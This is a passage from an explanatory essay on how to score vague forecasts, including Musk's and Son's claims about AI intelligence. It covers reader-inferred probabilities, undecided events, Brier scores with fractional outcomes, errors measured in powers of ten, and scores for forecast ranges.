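On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' inferred probabilities also differed by 0.5 or more, as if one reader had understood "20%" and another "70%". Stastny and Lehner suggest that when readers differ widely, the report did not really make a forecast. A resolver could make it a rule not to score any sentence on which readers differ by 0.5 or more.

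David Mandel, who studies the accuracy of intelligence forecasts, doubted that the readers had read the reports closely. They had to state their own forecast just before inferring the report's, and *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the two. The readers' own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, while the probabilities they inferred were clearly less accurate. Mandel argued that readers had probably relied on their own opinions because it is hard to get one number from an entire report.

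Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast will produce two strongly correlated sets of numbers, because both are high in summer, even though the copying is unbiased. They argued that the right baseline is the correlation between one reader's opinions and *another* reader's inferred probabilities, which averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 within the same reader. The difference between the squares of these figures, about 12%, is their rough estimate of how much of the variation in inferred probabilities comes from readers' own views.

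That is a good answer to the charge that readers repeated themselves. Lehner and Stastny's other argument is more debatable. They say that an author who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, so the method measures a report's accuracy as its readers understood it. That is sensible to measure for a public forecast, but the score then depends partly on the readers, so a low one doesn't prove that the forecaster had poor foresight. A resolver can reduce the bias Mandel worried about by not asking readers for their own forecasts first.

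### Events that nobody could decide

Raters reached no usable verdict on 50 of the 237 events in the 2012 study. Of the other 187, they judged 115 true, or 61%. Reporting that figure on its own assumes that the undecided events came true as often as the rest. The share for the full list would be 49% (115 of 237) if all 50 were false and 70% (165 of 237) if all 50 were true. The true share could lie anywhere between these limits, even if all 187 verdicts were right.

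Whether 61% is a good guess depends on why the raters left some events undecided. If they ran out of time, those events were probably much like the others. If they couldn't tell what the wording meant, there is less reason to think so, because authors may write most vaguely where they are least sure.

The range would be much wider for a typical AI pundit. Suppose that of 20 predictions, three came true, three failed and 14 were too vague to decide. The hit rate among decided predictions is 50%, but the limits are 15% and 85%, so we know almost nothing about the pundit's accuracy. Publishing the limits next to the hit rate makes this obvious.

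A stricter procedure can eliminate undecided events without making the events any clearer. In the 2018 study, the market's administrators resolved 103 of 105 questions, using their own discretion for all 28 vague ones.

### The Brier score, with whole and fractional outcomes

The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score, which *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) defines as the average of

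(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome. Lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. The average error that Lehner and colleagues used is not proper, as they acknowledge; they chose it because it is easy to understand. The table shows what a forecaster who believes that an event has a 75% chance should expect from each score.

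| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% (honest) | 0.19 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster gains by claiming certainty. A resolver who published such scores regularly would be teaching forecasters to exaggerate.

A resolver can also adjust the Brier score for raters' errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that a proper score remains proper after the adjustment if the error rates are known. With raters who are 88% accurate, a forecast of 0.75 scores −0.016 if they say "true" and 0.641 if they say "false", instead of the usual 0.0625 and 0.5625. If the event happened, raters say so 88% of the time, and the adjusted scores average exactly 0.0625. Only the average over many events is useful, because a single adjusted score means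 little and can even be negative, which an ordinary Brier score can't.

Meteorologists make a similar adjustment for faulty observations. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) notes that their adjusted score is proper over many forecasts only if the observation errors are independent of the forecast, given the truth. This is a good reason to hide the forecast from raters, as Lehner and colleagues did.

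*Fractional resolution* records the outcome as a number between 0 and 1 instead of forcing a choice between true and false. The Brier score stays proper. If a forecaster expects the outcome to average *m*, with variance *v*, the expected score for stating *p* is

(*p* − *m*)² + *v*

The forecaster can't change *v* by stating a different number, so the best choice is *p* = *m*. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general result that forecasters minimize their expected squared error by stating the mean of what they expect. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) makes the same point about outcomes that are themselves probabilities. However, the stated number is then no longer the probability that the forecast will come fully true. Someone who thinks that outcomes of 0.4 and 1 are equally likely should say 0.7, although the chance of the forecast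 coming fully true is only 0.5.

Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 0.75. The table compares the resulting Brier scores with those of people who called the same event an even chance or a certainty.

| Outcome | "Probably" (0.75) | "Even chance" (0.5) | "Certainly" (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1225 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |

Musk's forecast for 2025 was false on every acceptable reading, so the outcome is 0 and his "probably" scores 0.5625. If a resolver had also accepted the reading on which AI only had to know more than any one person, and had weighted all five readings equally, the outcome would have been 0.2 and the penalty would have fallen by nearly half, to 0.3025.

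### When a share of readings can be the outcome

A resolver can derive a fractional score from a vote among raters. If 12 of 20 raters say that a forecast came true, the resolver can record 0.6 instead of the majority verdict of 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that majority verdicts are the wrong target when the raters' disagreement is genuine. But some raters may have missed the evidence, in which case the resolver should show it to them and ask again before recording a fraction.

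A resolver can use the share of acceptable readings that came true as the outcome, provided the list was fixed before the resolver looked at the results and each reading is clearly true or false. The weights are harder to choose. If two of five equally weighted readings are true, the outcome is 0.4. Splitting one of the true readings into three near-copies makes four of seven true and raises the outcome to 0.57. Weighting each reading by the share of listeners who understood the forecast that way would prevent this, but it requires a survey, ideally from before the deadline. Without one, a resolver should group similar readings and publish the score under more than one set of weights.

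Fractional outcomes can also reward vagueness. Someone who gives a precise event a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose a rival also says 50%, but for a forecast so vague that half of its readings are bound to come true. The outcome is 0.5, so the rival gets a perfect score of 0 even though the forecast conveys no information. Every forecaster's expected score includes the variance *v*, which is low for a vague forecast because its outcome is never far from 0.5.

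There is a simple remedy, which is to score the forecast on each reading separately and then average the scores. If a share *f* of the readings is true, the result is

(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The extra term cancels the advantage. The vague rival now gets 0.25, the same as the person who forecast a precise event, and Musk-style "probably" with an outcome of 0.4 gets 0.3625 instead of 0.1225. Forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe, because the extra term doesn't depend on *p*. For the same reason, the term doesn't change the gap between people who forecast the same thing, so "probably" scores 0.1125 worse than "even chance" under both methods. A resolver can therefore use the plain fraction to rank forecasters on one shared question, but should average over readings when comparing forecasters who chose their own wording.

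### Multiples, in powers of ten

Probabilities leave out the multiple in a forecast such as "10,000 times smarter". If a reading of the forecast yields a multiple that can be checked, such as one for task length, a resolver can score how far off the number was. Percentage error, the obvious method, treats overestimates and underestimates very differently. The table compares a forecast of 10,000 with three possible results.

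| Actual multiple | Error as a share of the result | Error as a share of the forecast | Error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900% | 99% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 900% | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 9,900% | 2 |

The error in powers of ten is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the result. By this measure, a forecast that is 100 times too high is as wrong as one that is 100 times too low. Measuring the error as a share of the result instead favors low guesses, because they can never be off by more than 100%. Measuring it as a share of the forecast favors high guesses for the same reason.

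Gneiting showed that the choice of error measure can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. He simulated a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters 100,000 times each. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist won when he measured errors as a share of the actual price, and the optimist won when he measured them as a share of the forecast. The statistician came first only under squared error. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either tell forecasters the scoring method beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median.

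Scoring on a logarithmic scale doesn't remove that problem. Suppose someone thinks that multiples of 10, 100 and 10,000 are equally likely. The mean is 3,370 and the median is 100. The median minimizes the expected error in powers of ten, but about 215 minimizes the expected square of that error. An honest forecaster could state any of these numbers. Son has never said which kind of number his 10,000 is, and he told his shareholders that 100, two powers of ten lower, would be enough.

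The method works best for rates of growth. In October 2024, Musk forecast that AI would get "10 times better per year", or 10,000 times better after four years, and "maybe" 100,000. That forecast can't be scored until 2028, but a resolver can already calculate how much METR's time horizons would grow over those four years if either of two measured trends held throughout.

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in four years | Error of "10,000" | Error of "100,000" |
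|---|---|---|---|
| 129 days (trend since 2023) | about 2,600 times | 0.6 powers of ten | 1.6 |
| 207 days (the 2025 paper's trend) | about 130 times | 1.9 | 2.9 |

An error of 0.6 means Musk's forecast would be too high by a factor of about four, which is respectable for a remark about four years of technological change. He would get no credit for that if the forecast were scored only as true or false.

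When a forecast is stated as a multiple of human intelligence, the interpretation of "human intelligence" can matter more than the forecaster's error. Comparing the machine with all eight billion people combined, instead of with one person, changes the multiple by 9.9 powers of ten. A resolver should therefore report the error for each interpretation separately, because an average across interpretations that far apart would not be accurate for any of them.

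### Forecasts that give a range

In June 2024, Son forecast a range for AGI, 1 to 10 times a person's intelligence. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes a score for ranges that researchers used to rank predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths. The penalty is the width of the range. If the result falls outside the range, the penalty increases by 2/*α* times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range. *α* is the chance of a miss that the forecaster accepts, which is 0.2 for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.

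Son's range spans one power of ten. If it is treated as an 80% range, he gets a penalty of 1 for any result between 1 and 10. For a result of 100 he gets 11, which is 1 for the width of the range plus 10 (2/*α*) for missing by one power of ten. A more cautious rival who said "1 to 10,000" would get a penalty of 4 in both cases. The score therefore penalizes vagueness, but it penalizes false confidence more. Son never said how sure he was, though, and if his range were treated as a 50% range, his penalty for the same miss would be 5 instead of 11.

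Forecasts that give a range for the *probability*, such as a 60% to 80% chance of rain, are much harder to score. Theorists call these imprecise forecasts, and forecasters may make them because their evidence doesn't support a single number. Konek cites a 2012 proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no continuous numerical score for such forecasts can ensure that the honest answer always does better than any other, a property called strict propriety. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a similar result and adds that any scoring rule that never penalises honesty must give every forecast the same score.

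A strictly proper score would have to meet two conflicting requirements. Someone who believes the probability is exactly 60% must expect a better score for saying "60%" than for saying "60% to 80%". Someone who believes only that it lies between 60% and 80% must expect a score at least as good for stating the range as for saying "60%", whichever probability in the range is correct. If the correct probability is 60%, the expected score for "60%" would have to be both better than the range's and no better than it.

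Singh and colleagues get round this by having the person who will use the forecast randomly choose a rule for turning a range into a decision. The user draws the rule after receiving the forecast, and tells the forecaster only how likely each rule is. One draw might put all the weight on the lower end of the range and another might split it evenly. If the user announced a fixed rule in advance, such as taking the midpoint, a forecaster could say "70%" and get the same score as for "60% to 80%". With a random rule, a forecaster who misstates either end will score worse on some of the draws, so honesty is the best strategy. This assumes that forecasters weigh the ends of their own range by whatever rule the user draws, which someone with no opinion between 60% and 80% might refuse to do.

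Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that the quality of an imprecise forecast depends on the decision somebody will base on it and on a model of how the data arise. A resolver could therefore find that the same range is useful to an investor deciding whether to build a data centre but useless to a government deciding whether to regulate one. They also show that the imprecise forecast with the best score need not be well calibrated, although for precise probabilities the two goals agree.

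These results concern unclear probabilities of clearly defined events. In forecasts about "smarter" machines, the event is usually unclear too, and nobody has a comparable theory for that combination. Averaging the readers' answers into one inferred probability avoids the impossibility results by discarding the range. A resolver can keep the range by calculating the score at both ends. If readers take "likely" to mean anything from 0.55 to 0.85, the Brier score lies between 0.02 and 0.20 if the event happens and between 0.30 and 0.72 if it doesn't.
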